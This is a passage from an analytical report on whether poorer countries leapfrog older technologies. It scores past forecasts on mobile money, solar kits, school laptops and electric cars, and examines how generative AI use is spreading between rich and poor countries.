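The government's plans had a mixed record. In 2009 it wanted the capacity to build 500,000 such vehicles a year by 2011, but the industry sold about 8,000 that year. In 2012 it aimed for total sales of 5 million by 2020, which the industry slightly exceeded. In 2020 it aimed for a fifth of new vehicle sales by 2025, and the actual share was more than double that. These were targets rather than forecasts, but they show how hard the pace was to predict, even for the government funding the industry.

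Chinese firms had never matched foreign ones at making petrol engines, but that weakness mattered much less in electric cars, where established carmakers' expertise in engines was of little use. This is close to the conditions in Brezis and colleagues' model, in which a new method at first looks poor to experienced producers.

Yet China skipped less than this suggests. By 2009 it was already the world's largest car market, with thousands of parts suppliers and decades of joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Its battery industry had started with smaller products. BYD began in 1995 as a maker of rechargeable batteries and soon supplied mobile phone companies, and CATL, now the largest maker of car batteries, grew out of a firm that made batteries for portable electronics. The government also provided support, which Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington,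 estimated at about 231 billion dollars from 2009 to 2023.

Few poorer countries could copy this. Vietnam's VinFast, which switched from petrol to electric cars in 2022, lost about 3 billion dollars in 2024.

### Do ordinary firms skip steps?

Samsung and BYD are exceptional, so they are poor evidence about a clothing workshop or a grocer. The best evidence on firms like those comes from *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022), a World Bank study. Comin also produced the historical estimates of adoption lags. Between 2019 and 2021, interviewers questioned more than 13,000 farms, factories and service businesses in 11 countries, from Malawi and Burkina Faso to Poland and South Korea. They asked which methods each firm used for particular tasks, such as taking payments or harvesting, and which it used most. The researchers scored the methods from 1, the most basic,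 to 5, the most advanced.

Most firms were far from 5, and many that had computers and the internet still did most of their work by simpler methods. South Korea and Kenya have similar populations, but the most advanced fifth of Korean firms outnumbered all of Kenya's formal firms with five or more workers by almost two to one.

The survey covered each firm only once, so the researchers tested for leapfrogging indirectly. They assumed that large firms adopt a technology earlier than small ones. If a new technology let firms skip a step, small firms should use it nearly as often as large ones, without having adopted the older method. Mobile phones and landlines showed that pattern, but almost nothing else did. Clothing makers, for example, can design by hand, with simple drawing software or with advanced three-dimensional software. The more advanced the method, the larger the firms that used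 it. Cirera and colleagues concluded that firms mostly upgrade gradually and that leapfrogging within a task is rare.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on small firms than on the order in which firms adopt technologies. A single survey can show that small firms have not jumped ahead, but not whether a large firm with three-dimensional software ever bought the simple version. Firm size is also an imperfect stand-in for time, since large firms differ from small ones in money and skills as well.

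Renting might let a small business use a machine that it could never afford to buy. Hello Tractor, a platform based in Kenya, connects tractor owners with farmers who need a tractor for a few days. In Kenya, 55 per cent of the farms surveyed rented tractors, and 37 per cent of those renters, or about a fifth of all the farms surveyed, used a digital platform. In Senegal only 8 per cent of renters used a platform, and in Brazil and Vietnam none did. Larger farms were more likely than small ones to rent through a platform, which is discouraging, although the survey left out farms with fewer than five workers, which these platforms are meant to serve.

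### Scores on the four tests

The use test needs some adjustment for factories, where it compares firms' and buyers' use of the new technology with that of firms and buyers in rich countries.

| Test | School laptops | New factories |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Fail. OLPC delivered about 3 million laptops, against at least 100 million forecast | Not scored. The hopes of the 1980s had no number or date, and China's plans for electric cars were targets |
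| Skipping | Fail. The laptops still needed electricity, trained teachers and suitable lessons | Partial. Korean firms skipped generations of chips and engines, and Chinese carmakers never had to master the petrol engine. Most firms in the World Bank survey upgraded gradually |
| Use | Fail. Pupils in Peru used the laptops, but little for lessons, and most in Paraguay hardly used them | Pass for electric cars in China. Fail for most firms surveyed in poorer countries |
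| Benefit | Fail. Trials in Peru found no gain in test scores or years of schooling | Partial. Electronics helped to make South Korea and Taiwan rich, but Brazil's protected computer industry fell behind |

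## How often were leapfrogging forecasts right, and what set the successes apart?

Of twelve dated leapfrogging forecasts that can now be checked, five came true or nearly did. Nine were too high, including at least two of those five. Forecasts about phones and the internet did well, but most of those about mobile money, solar kits and school laptops missed by a wide margin. No technology has clearly passed the tests of use or benefit.

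### The scorecard

Each of the twelve forecasts concerned poorer countries and gave a number and a date that has now passed. The set excludes targets, such as the Broadband Commission's, company pledges, such as M-KOPA's million homes, and the International Energy Agency's solar projection, which covered the whole world. A forecast passes the arrival test if the outcome reached at least 90 per cent of the forecast number by the date, so a forecast that was much too low still passes. Outcomes are counted in the way the forecaster most likely meant.

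Hardly any forecaster put a number on skipping, use or benefit, so the last three columns give the result for the technology as a whole. Nobody seems to have made a dated forecast about the technologies in the bottom three rows.

| Forecast | Outcome | Arrival | Skipping | Use | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safaricom, 1999: 3 million mobile subscribers in Kenya by 2020 | Over 60 million subscriptions | Pass | Pass | Fail | Partial |
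| GSMA, 2014: 525 million mobile subscribers in sub-Saharan Africa by 2020 | About 495 million | Pass | Pass | Fail | Partial |
| McKinsey, 2013: 600 million internet users in Africa by 2025 | About 660 million | Pass | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| McKinsey, 2013: 360 million smartphones in Africa by 2025 | Probably reached | Pass | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| CGAP, GSMA and McKinsey, 2009: 364 million poor people without bank accounts using mobile money by 2012 | About 82 million registered customers of all kinds | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
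| Vodacom, 2010: 10 million M-Pesa users in South Africa within three years | 1.2 million sign-ups | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| Vodacom, 2014: 10 million within five years | Closed in 2016 with 76,000 active users | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| McKinsey, 2016: 1.6 billion more people with financial accounts by 2025 | About 1.5 billion by 2024 | Pass | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| World Bank and Bloomberg, 2016: solar products in 99 million off-grid households by 2020 | About 22 million on the narrow count | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
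| World Bank and Bloomberg, 2016: 15 million solar televisions and 7 million fans by 2020 | Main companies sold about a million appliances a year | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| World Bank, 2018: 740 million people using off-grid solar by 2022 | 490 million | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| One Laptop per Child, 2005: at least 100 million laptops by the end of 2007 | About 3 million, years late | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
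| Rooftop solar | No dated forecast | Not scored | Fail | Partial | Partial |
| E-government | No dated forecast | Not scored | Fail | Fail | Partial |
| New factories | No dated forecast | Not scored | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### Which way the errors ran

Of the twelve forecasts, nine were too high and two were too low. The twelfth, for smartphones, probably came true, but the available counts don't show by how much. If errors were equally likely in each direction, nine or more of eleven would be too high only about 3 per cent of the time, so the imbalance is probably not due to chance, although several of the forecasts came from the same organisations.

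Apart from Safaricom's forecast and those for laptops, few of the forecasts fit the explanation that forecasters underestimate cheap hardware people buy for themselves and overestimate programmes that institutions run. Families bought solar kits and televisions for themselves, and those forecasts were too high. China's government ran its own electric car programme, and the industry reached more than double its 2025 target. It is also unclear whether forecasts of social gains were usually too high, because the few that included numbers, such as McKinsey's 95 million jobs from digital finance, can't be checked.

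The forecaster's starting point explains more about which forecasts succeeded. In 2009 McKinsey forecast that mobile money would have 360 million users by 2012, if operators matched the adoption rates of some early movers. That was 21 per cent of the 1.7 billion people it expected to have a phone but no bank account by then. Among the early services, average take-up was 22 per cent in Eastern Europe, the best region, and about 5 per cent in Asia. The forecast in effect assumed that the whole developing world would catch up with the best region in three years.

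The 82 million registered customers in the GSMA's 2012 survey made up about 5 per cent of that market, and the roughly 30 million active ones less than 2 per cent. Vodacom made a similar mistake when it expected South Africans to adopt M-Pesa as Kenyans had. The GSMA's 2014 phone forecast, which was based on fifteen years of African sales, was only 6 per cent too high.

### Turning the counts into rates

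Five passes out of twelve is 42 per cent, but a simple percentage is misleading when there are few cases. No technology out of eight passed the benefit test, and a rate of zero would imply that none ever could. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With k successes in n cases, his estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

That gives (5 + 1) / (12 + 2), or 43 per cent, for arrival and (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10 per cent, for benefit.

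Laplace's rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The same assumption gives a 95 per cent interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate. For k successes in n cases, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Forecasts of the same technology get the same results on the last three tests, so each technology counts only once on those tests.

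| Test | Cases | Passes | Laplace's estimate | 95% interval | Estimate if a partial pass counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 12 forecasts | 5 | 43% | 19–68% | No partial passes |
| Skipping | 8 technologies | 1 | 20% | 3–48% | 60% |
| Use | 8 technologies | 0 | 10% | 0–34% | 30% |
| Benefit | 8 technologies | 0 | 10% | 0–34% | 80% |

With only twelve cases, the intervals are very wide, and the share of leapfrogging forecasts that pass the arrival test could be anywhere from one in five to two in three. The estimate for benefit is 80 per cent if any measurable gain counts and 10 per cent if the technology must deliver the gains promised. Seven of the eight technologies brought somebody a measurable gain, such as cheaper fish in Kerala or less spending on kerosene in India, but none clearly delivered what its enthusiasts had promised.

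*Global Economic Prospects 2008* (Burns, Timmer and colleagues, 2008) provides a larger sample. The World Bank's historical data include 67 cases of a technology invented between 1975 and 2000 gaining a foothold in a developing country. In six of these, use of the technology grew to half the level of the leading countries. Laplace's estimate of the success rate is 7/69, again 10 per cent, with an interval of 4 to 18 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 67 cases involve only a few technologies. An *Economist* article, which NextBillion reposted as *The Limits of Leapfrogging* (2008), mistakenly described the cases as 67 new technologies.

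### What distorts the rates

The twelve forecasts are not independent either. Vodacom's two forecasts concerned the same service in the same country, and three others came from successive editions of one solar report. A stricter approach counts each technology once. Phones and the mobile internet are then successes, while mobile money, solar kits and laptops are failures. With two successes in five, the estimate stays at 43 per cent, but the interval widens to 12 to 78 per cent.

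People also remember successes, and anyone who knew only about mobile money in Kenya would badly overestimate the chances of the next service. GSMA's *State of the Industry* (2013) reported that 14 mobile money services had grown quickly, about 18 per cent of the 78 providers surveyed, while others had struggled. According to Mobile Payments Today's *Active mobile money users up 64 percent worldwide in 2013, GSMA says* (2014), there were 179 services in 75 countries at the end of 2012, which would put the share at about 8 per cent, though some of those services were too new to judge.

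Some failures are also famous, which is partly why the table includes One Laptop per Child and Vodacom's South African service. Nobody has drawn a random sample of leapfrogging forecasts, so it is hard to say whether these rates are too high or too low.

Nine of the twelve forecasts came from organisations that sold, funded or promoted the technology, and two of those nine passed. The other three, which McKinsey made alone, all passed. This fits the idea that promoters exaggerate, although McKinsey advises companies in these industries and helped to produce the mobile money forecast that failed. The clearest exception is Safaricom, which had good reason to exaggerate its market but made a forecast that was about twenty times too low.

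Forecasters may also have little reason to be careful. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that the incentives for accuracy in long-range forecasting exercises were usually unclear or weak. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the results.

A forecast's score also depends on the cut-off date. In 2012 the mobile money forecast of 364 million was more than four times the number of registered customers. By June 2013 there were 203 million, and the forecast was less than twice as high. Storchi counts 593 million accounts active each month in 2025, well above the forecast, although many of their owners also have bank accounts. The forecast was badly wrong for an operator deciding how much to invest in 2009, but it was better than its score suggests as a guide to whether mobile money would ever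 become common. The laptop forecast was wrong at every later cut-off date too.

If the rule required the outcome to reach the full forecast number on the narrowest published count, the GSMA's phone forecast would fail, as would McKinsey's forecasts for internet users and financial accounts. That would leave two passes in twelve, for an estimated arrival rate of 21 per cent and an interval of 5 to 45 per cent. On the widest count of solar products, about 90 million off-grid households probably had one by the end of 2020, enough for the 2016 forecast to pass and raise the estimate to 50 per cent. The estimate therefore ranges from about a fifth to a half, depending on how success is defined.

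### How other technology forecasts have fared

Leapfrogging forecasts seem to come true about as often as long-range technology forecasts in general. The best comparison is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents, including *Limits to Growth* (1972). Of these, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 47 out of 128 (37 per cent) for technology forecasts and lowest for economic forecasts, at 17 out of 91.

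Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Safaricom's forecast fails under that rule because Kenya passed three million subscriptions more than ten years early. At most four of the twelve leapfrogging forecasts would then pass. Most were also for dates less than ten years away, which should have made them easier to get right.

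Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only two affected accuracy, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked. Forecasts that looked less far ahead were more accurate, and so were those based on numbers. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A larger study in 2012 extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). It also found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion.

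In Mullins's later study, 48 per cent of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of those from experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so their low success rate may reflect the faults of that report more than those of experts. The study also found no clear difference between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty.

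Both Fye's and Mullins's teams found forecasts as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict the optimism of leapfrogging forecasts. Their measure explains some of the difference, because it compares the forecast date with the date the event happened. It would leave out forecasts of events that never happened, such as Vodacom's forecast of ten million South African customers.

The subject of a forecast seems to matter as well. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication did. The leapfrogging forecasts look similar. All four about phones and the internet passed, but only one of the other eight did. Mobile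 money and school laptops are also digital, however, so being digital was not enough.

All these hit rates depend on how hard the questions were. Mullins, for example, checked a forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000, which was easy to predict. Muehlhauser, whose foundation commissioned the study, concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past exercises of this kind, because forecasters had rarely said how confident they were and many forecasts were vague. He also did not find the studies' comparisons with random guessing convincing.

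### What the successes had in common

Burns and colleagues give several reasons why phones, computers and the internet spread faster than older networks. The newer technologies cost less to build and need fewer, though more skilled, workers to maintain. Private firms often compete to supply them, whereas state monopolies ran many of the older networks and could expand only as far as their budgets allowed. Users pay little and can share. The *Economist* article added that mobile phones work by radio, that generators can power their base stations and that people who can't read can use them. According to the article, few other technologies had these advantages. It mentioned a plan to connect every hospital in Ethiopia to the internet, which ended when it became clear that the hospitals had more pressing problems.

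Phones inspired many of these explanations, so other cases are a better test of them. In the table below, a complement counts as in place if people did not have to build or recruit it for the new technology, and a rival counts as weak if most users had no good alternative.

| Case | Complements in place | Small payments by users | Private profit | Network effects | Weak rival | Spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
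| Mobile phones in Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mobile internet in Africa | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| M-Pesa in Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M-Pesa in South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Solar kits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Solar panels in Pakistan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UPI payments in India | Yes | Free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
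| School laptops | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The successes and failures differ most clearly in whether the complements a technology needs were already in place. Three of the four technologies that had them spread widely, compared with one of the four that did not. That one was M-Pesa in Kenya, where Safaricom recruited thousands of agents itself. Vodacom tried to do the same in South Africa, and its 2014 relaunch had 8,800 outlets, according to Engineering News' *Vodacom reviewing its sluggish M-Pesa business*. Kenya, with fewer people, had about twice as many in early 2010. Solar kits had their complements but did not spread widely. A lantern needs little besides sunlight, but many families could not afford even a small kit.

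Whether people could pay in small amounts doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Few people took up Vodacom's offer even though they could pay in small amounts, while Pakistanis bought solar panels despite having to pay the full price upfront. Prepaid credit clearly helped phones spread, but longer payment periods did not make Rwandan families willing to pay more for solar kits.

Private profit gives a company a reason to keep going, repair things and look for more customers, but M-Pesa still failed in South Africa, and most solar kit companies still lose money. UPI is a not-for-profit system, yet it spread faster than almost anything else in the table. India's government also enrolled more than a billion people in the Aadhaar identity system without selling it to anyone.

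Network effects make large successes and large failures more likely, because people have little reason to join a service until enough others use it. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Why did M-Pesa fail in South Africa?* quotes Vodacom's chief executive, Shameel Joosub, as saying that M-Pesa's success there depended on "achieving a critical mass of users". M-Pesa never reached one. Adoption also jumped after a slow start in Burns and colleagues' historical data, where newer technologies that went on to spread took an average of 16 years from invention to reach 5 per cent of the leaders' level and only three more to reach 25 per cent. A forecaster who sees early growth has to guess whether the service is about to take off or stall. Pakistan's solar panels spread without such network effects.

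A new technology's success seems to depend more on the price and quality of existing alternatives than on whether any exist. According to Payments Industry Intelligence, about 75 per cent of South African adults already had bank accounts, and their banks worked well enough. Most buyers of solar panels in Pakistan had a grid connection but bought panels because grid electricity was so expensive. Pupils in rural Peru had hardly any computers before the laptops came, so there was no existing alternative, but the laptops still did not help them learn.

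These cases also cast doubt on the idea that good policy must come first. UNCTAD says countries need strategic innovation policies, sound infrastructure and institutions, and suitable technical standards to support leapfrogging, which fits South Korea's mobile phone industry. But weak institutions can speed up the spread of products that people can buy without relying on those institutions. Bad electricity contracts helped create the demand for solar panels in Pakistan, and bad landlines did the same for mobile phones in Kenya.

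Eight cases are very few for testing five explanations, and anyone who rates them already knows how they ended. Kenya had shops before M-Pesa, so one could argue that the complements were already in place there. Four of the five cases with complements in place would then be successes, as would none of the three without them, which looks like strong evidence for the rule about complements. But South Africa also had shops, so the same argument would apply there.

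## How is AI spreading between rich and poor countries now?

AI reached almost every country within a year and a half of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but people in poorer countries use it much less. Microsoft estimates that in the second quarter of 2026 about 29 per cent of working-age people in rich countries used generative AI, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. The estimates are rough, especially for phone users and China.

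### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Few governments count AI users, so most comparisons between countries rely on Microsoft's AI user share, the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how they calculate it.

They start with Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data, leaving out anyone with under 90 minutes of use a month. They then work out what share of the remaining users visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. Because many people have no computer, they multiply this share by a device factor, which depends on the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. Finally, they estimate the number of phone users from the ratio of phone to computer web traffic:

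D = share of Windows users who use AI × device factor

M = D × (phone traffic ÷ computer traffic)

AI user share = D + M − D × M

The last term avoids double-counting people who use AI on both devices. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's Windows users use AI and its device factor is 0.25. D is then 10 per cent. If phones carry 1.2 times as much traffic as computers, M is 12 per cent, and the AI user share is 10 + 12 − 1.2, or 20.8 per cent.

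### Which way the errors run

Two of the adjustments probably make poor countries look closer to rich ones than they are. The device factor never falls below 0.1, so the country with the fewest computers gets the same factor however few it has. If only 2 per cent of its people had a computer, the estimate of D would be five times too high. In parts of Europe, most people refuse to share their data, so Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world average, which lowers the figure if it is above average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average and the world average share is 20 per cent, a measured share of 40 per cent becomes 30.

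The way Misra and colleagues account for phones could make their estimates too high or too low. They assume that people who have only a phone use AI as readily as people with a computer, which is doubtful where computers belong mainly to office workers and students. But if a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they replace it with the average, which lowers the estimate in places where nearly everyone goes online by phone. They acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are difficult to check.

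Many African countries have no estimate of their own. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have the same estimated rate of AI use in the 2025 data, 8.71 per cent, because Misra and colleagues pooled countries for which they had too little data. About 69 per cent of people in Ghana are online, compared with about 24 per cent in Niger, so the two countries are very unlikely to use AI equally.

China affects the totals most. Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China, Russia and Iran are limited, but estimate that China's share rose from 8 to 20 per cent, or more than 195 million users, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's official internet survey, counted 515 million users in June 2025.

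Microsoft's averages imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in what it calls the Global North, so the Global South, with roughly 4.2 billion of them, must include China. Using the official Chinese count of AI users would raise the share of working-age people in the South who use AI in mid-2025 from 13 to about 21 per cent, close to the North's 23. The true figure is probably in between, because the official survey includes children and older people and may count people who have barely tried AI. Outside China, the South's share would still be only 11 or 12 per cent.

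### Why the gap widened while the ratio hardly moved

Microsoft published second-quarter figures for 147 economies on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The table's earlier figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and its latest come from a September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9.

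| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio, North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the second half of 2025, AI adoption grew by 7.9 per cent in the North and 7.6 per cent in the South, which is almost the same rate. The North started from a higher level, so it gained more in percentage points, 1.8 against the South's 1.0. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes a widening divide, with adoption growing nearly twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points.

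When two groups grow at the same rate from different levels, the ratio between them stays constant but the gap in percentage points widens. In an extreme case, South Korea's share grew by 43 per cent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 and Laos's by 31 per cent, but South Korea gained 11 points and Laos less than two.

Neither measure shows poorer countries catching up. The South's share grew proportionally faster in the second quarter of 2026, by 5.2 per cent against the North's 4.7, but rounding alone could explain the difference. The gap in percentage points must eventually shrink if rich countries approach a ceiling. The South's share rose by 3.1 points in about a year, and at that pace it would reach the North's mid-2025 level in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North.

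A country's income predicts its AI user share well, with some exceptions. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI user share and GDP per person. Jordan, with a GDP of about 4,500 dollars per person, had a share of 25.4 per cent in their data, almost the same as the United States at 26.3. Japan had 16.7 per cent, less than Jamaica or Colombia. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share in the second quarter of 2026, at 73.3 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the United States, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

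### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, because more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years. According to the World Bank, steam power took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries already account for a large share of visits to ChatGPT.

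The first three figures in the World Bank's comparison measure how long a technology took to arrive, while the last measures who uses it now. The country groups also differ, since "lower-income" includes the poorest countries and "middle-income" leaves them out. Yan Liu and He Wang estimated in the World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024) that middle-income countries produced more than half of the traffic to leading AI sites and low-income countries less than 1 per cent. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so their large share of visits is unsurprising. By these figures, people in high-income countries made roughly four times as many visits per person as people in middle-income ones.

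AI has clearly reached countries faster than earlier technologies did, but the size of its lead depends on the starting date. Liu and Wang found that generative AI had reached almost all economies within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. Counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design used in today's chatbots, the delay is nearly seven years. The average lag for the internet in the WIPO working paper is six years, counted from 1983.

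The level of use is a better test, and by that test the World Bank's conclusion looks right. The ITU estimates that about 16 per cent of the world's people used the internet in 2005, some 14 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public. AI passed that level about three years after ChatGPT's release. Internet use was also spread much less evenly at that stage. About 51 per cent of people in developed countries were online in 2005, against about 8 per cent in developing ones, a ratio of more than six to one. For AI the ratio is less than two to one. Microsoft's adjustments may overstate AI use in poorer countries, but probably not by enough to explain a difference that large.

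However, AI arrived after the internet, so new users needed only a web page, not a new cable, tower or device. An earlier app may therefore be a fairer comparison. TikTok had a billion monthly users about four years after its international launch in 2017. AI has probably spread faster, but by a year or two rather than decades.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for the United States, where the internet took about five years to reach a level of adoption that AI reached in two. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the report. The comparison is sound because it measures the same thing in the same country, but it doesn't show how quickly AI spreads from rich countries to poor ones.

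### Do people who are online use AI equally?

Misra and colleagues found that the gap in AI use disappeared when they counted only internet users. They took the 15 countries with the lowest internet use for which they had separate estimates, and divided the share of people using AI in each country by the share online. On average, 23 per cent of internet users in those countries used AI, against 20 per cent in the other countries. Among all working-age people, the shares were 9 and 17 per cent. Counting only internet users raised the share from 12 to 34 per cent in Zambia and from 10 to 33 per cent in Pakistan. The researchers concluded that the main barrier to AI use in these countries was a lack of internet access rather than a lack of demand.

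The conclusion is probably too strong. The other countries include many middle-income ones with fairly low AI use, so 20 per cent isn't a figure for rich countries. Microsoft's averages for the two halves of the world make a more direct comparison:

| Early 2026 | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
| Are online | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
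| AI users as a share of people online | 31% | 23% | 1.30 |
| AI users as a share of people with basic digital skills | 39% | 32% | 1.23 |

On these figures, internet access accounts for about half of the gap in proportional terms, and adding digital skills brings that to nearly two-thirds. Price, language, jobs or errors in the data could explain the rest.

Dividing by internet use also magnifies small errors. Misra and colleagues' full table gives a share of 55 per cent for internet users in Burundi and 51 per cent in Chad, higher than in Norway. Both figures are almost certainly wrong, because each is a regional average divided by a very small number of internet users. The 15 countries have their own estimates, but the same problem affects them too, though less. If twice as many Pakistanis were online as the official figure showed, the share there would fall from 33 per cent to under 17.

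The two measures also differ in age range, because the AI user share covers people aged 15 to 64 and the internet figures cover everyone, including small children. If 35 per cent of a country's people are online, two-fifths of its people are under 15, and one in five of those children uses the internet, then about 45 per cent of people aged 15 and over are online. An AI user share of 12 per cent would then mean that about 27 per cent of internet users in that older group use AI, rather than the 34 per cent found by dividing 12 by 35.

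People online in a poor country are mostly its younger, richer and better-educated residents, while in a rich country nearly everybody is online. A fair comparison of AI use would therefore match similar groups, such as students in Lusaka and students in London. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly.

The World Bank's estimates, based on web traffic, suggest the opposite. In 2025 Liu and two colleagues estimated that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. These figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, and this lowers the upper-middle-income average. Web traffic may also miss people who use the phone app. Misra and colleagues add that an earlier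 World Bank ranking by traffic put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, where a few heavy users can distort the result.

DataReportal, a research firm, published survey figures in 2025 in which about 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, more than in any other country surveyed. Misra and colleagues' figure for Kenya is 22 per cent, although it covers all AI services. People who answer online surveys in Kenya are probably keener internet users than most. AI use in poor countries most likely falls between the World Bank's estimates and the survey figures, with internet users there somewhat less likely to use AI than those in rich countries.

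### How much people use AI, and for what

In Microsoft's figures, a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Appel and colleagues instead measured the amount of use, from a sample of one million conversations with Claude in August 2025. Their index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with an index of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

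| Country | Claude use per person (index) | Microsoft's AI user share, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 | 33.9% |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 58.6% |
| Canada | 2.9 | 33.5% |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 11.7% |
| India | 0.27 | 14.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 8.7% (regional average) |

The share of people who use AI is about four times as high in Singapore as in India, but Claude use per person is 17 times as high. The average user in Singapore would be about four times as active as the average user in India if Claude were typical of all chatbots, but Claude is especially popular with programmers, and Indians may prefer ChatGPT or a free rival. Israel, which has a large software industry, ranks first on this index of Claude use but twelfth on Microsoft's. The index therefore supports the idea that the gap in intensity of use is wider than the gap in the share of people who use AI, as it was for older technologies,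 but it doesn't show how much wider.

Countries also differ in how they use AI. More than half of Claude use in India is for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, while countries that use Claude heavily use it more for education, science and business. People in low-use countries are more likely to hand Claude a whole task, and those in high-use countries to work through it with Claude. Appel and colleagues found this difference even after accounting for the mix of tasks. One likely reason use differs is that the first users in a poorer country are mostly software workers, many serving foreign clients, and other occupations follow later.

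A third measure is use by firms, which can differ widely from use by individuals. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks the same questions of firms with ten or more workers in every member country. In 2025, 42 per cent of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 8 per cent of Polish firms. Yet on Microsoft's figures for that year, nearly the same share of working-age people used AI in both countries, 26.6 per cent in Denmark and 26.4 per cent in Poland. Many Poles evidently used chatbots on their own initiative, although few Polish firms had built AI into their work.

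That comparison covers two fairly rich countries, and similar surveys of firms in the poorest countries are scarce. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78 per cent of companies used AI in at least one part of the business, but its respondents are not a random sample of the world's firms. The World Bank's earlier survey of firms in 11 countries found that many with computers still did most of their work by simpler methods, so light use of AI there would not be surprising. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists management among the barriers to adoption, along with electricity, connectivity, data, skills and institutions.

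### Language and price

Chatbots learn mostly from text, and far more of it is in English than in Yoruba or Khmer. Microsoft attributes much of Asia's recent growth in AI use to better performance in local languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89 and 80. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the global increase. In South Korea, ChatGPT use rose sharply after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

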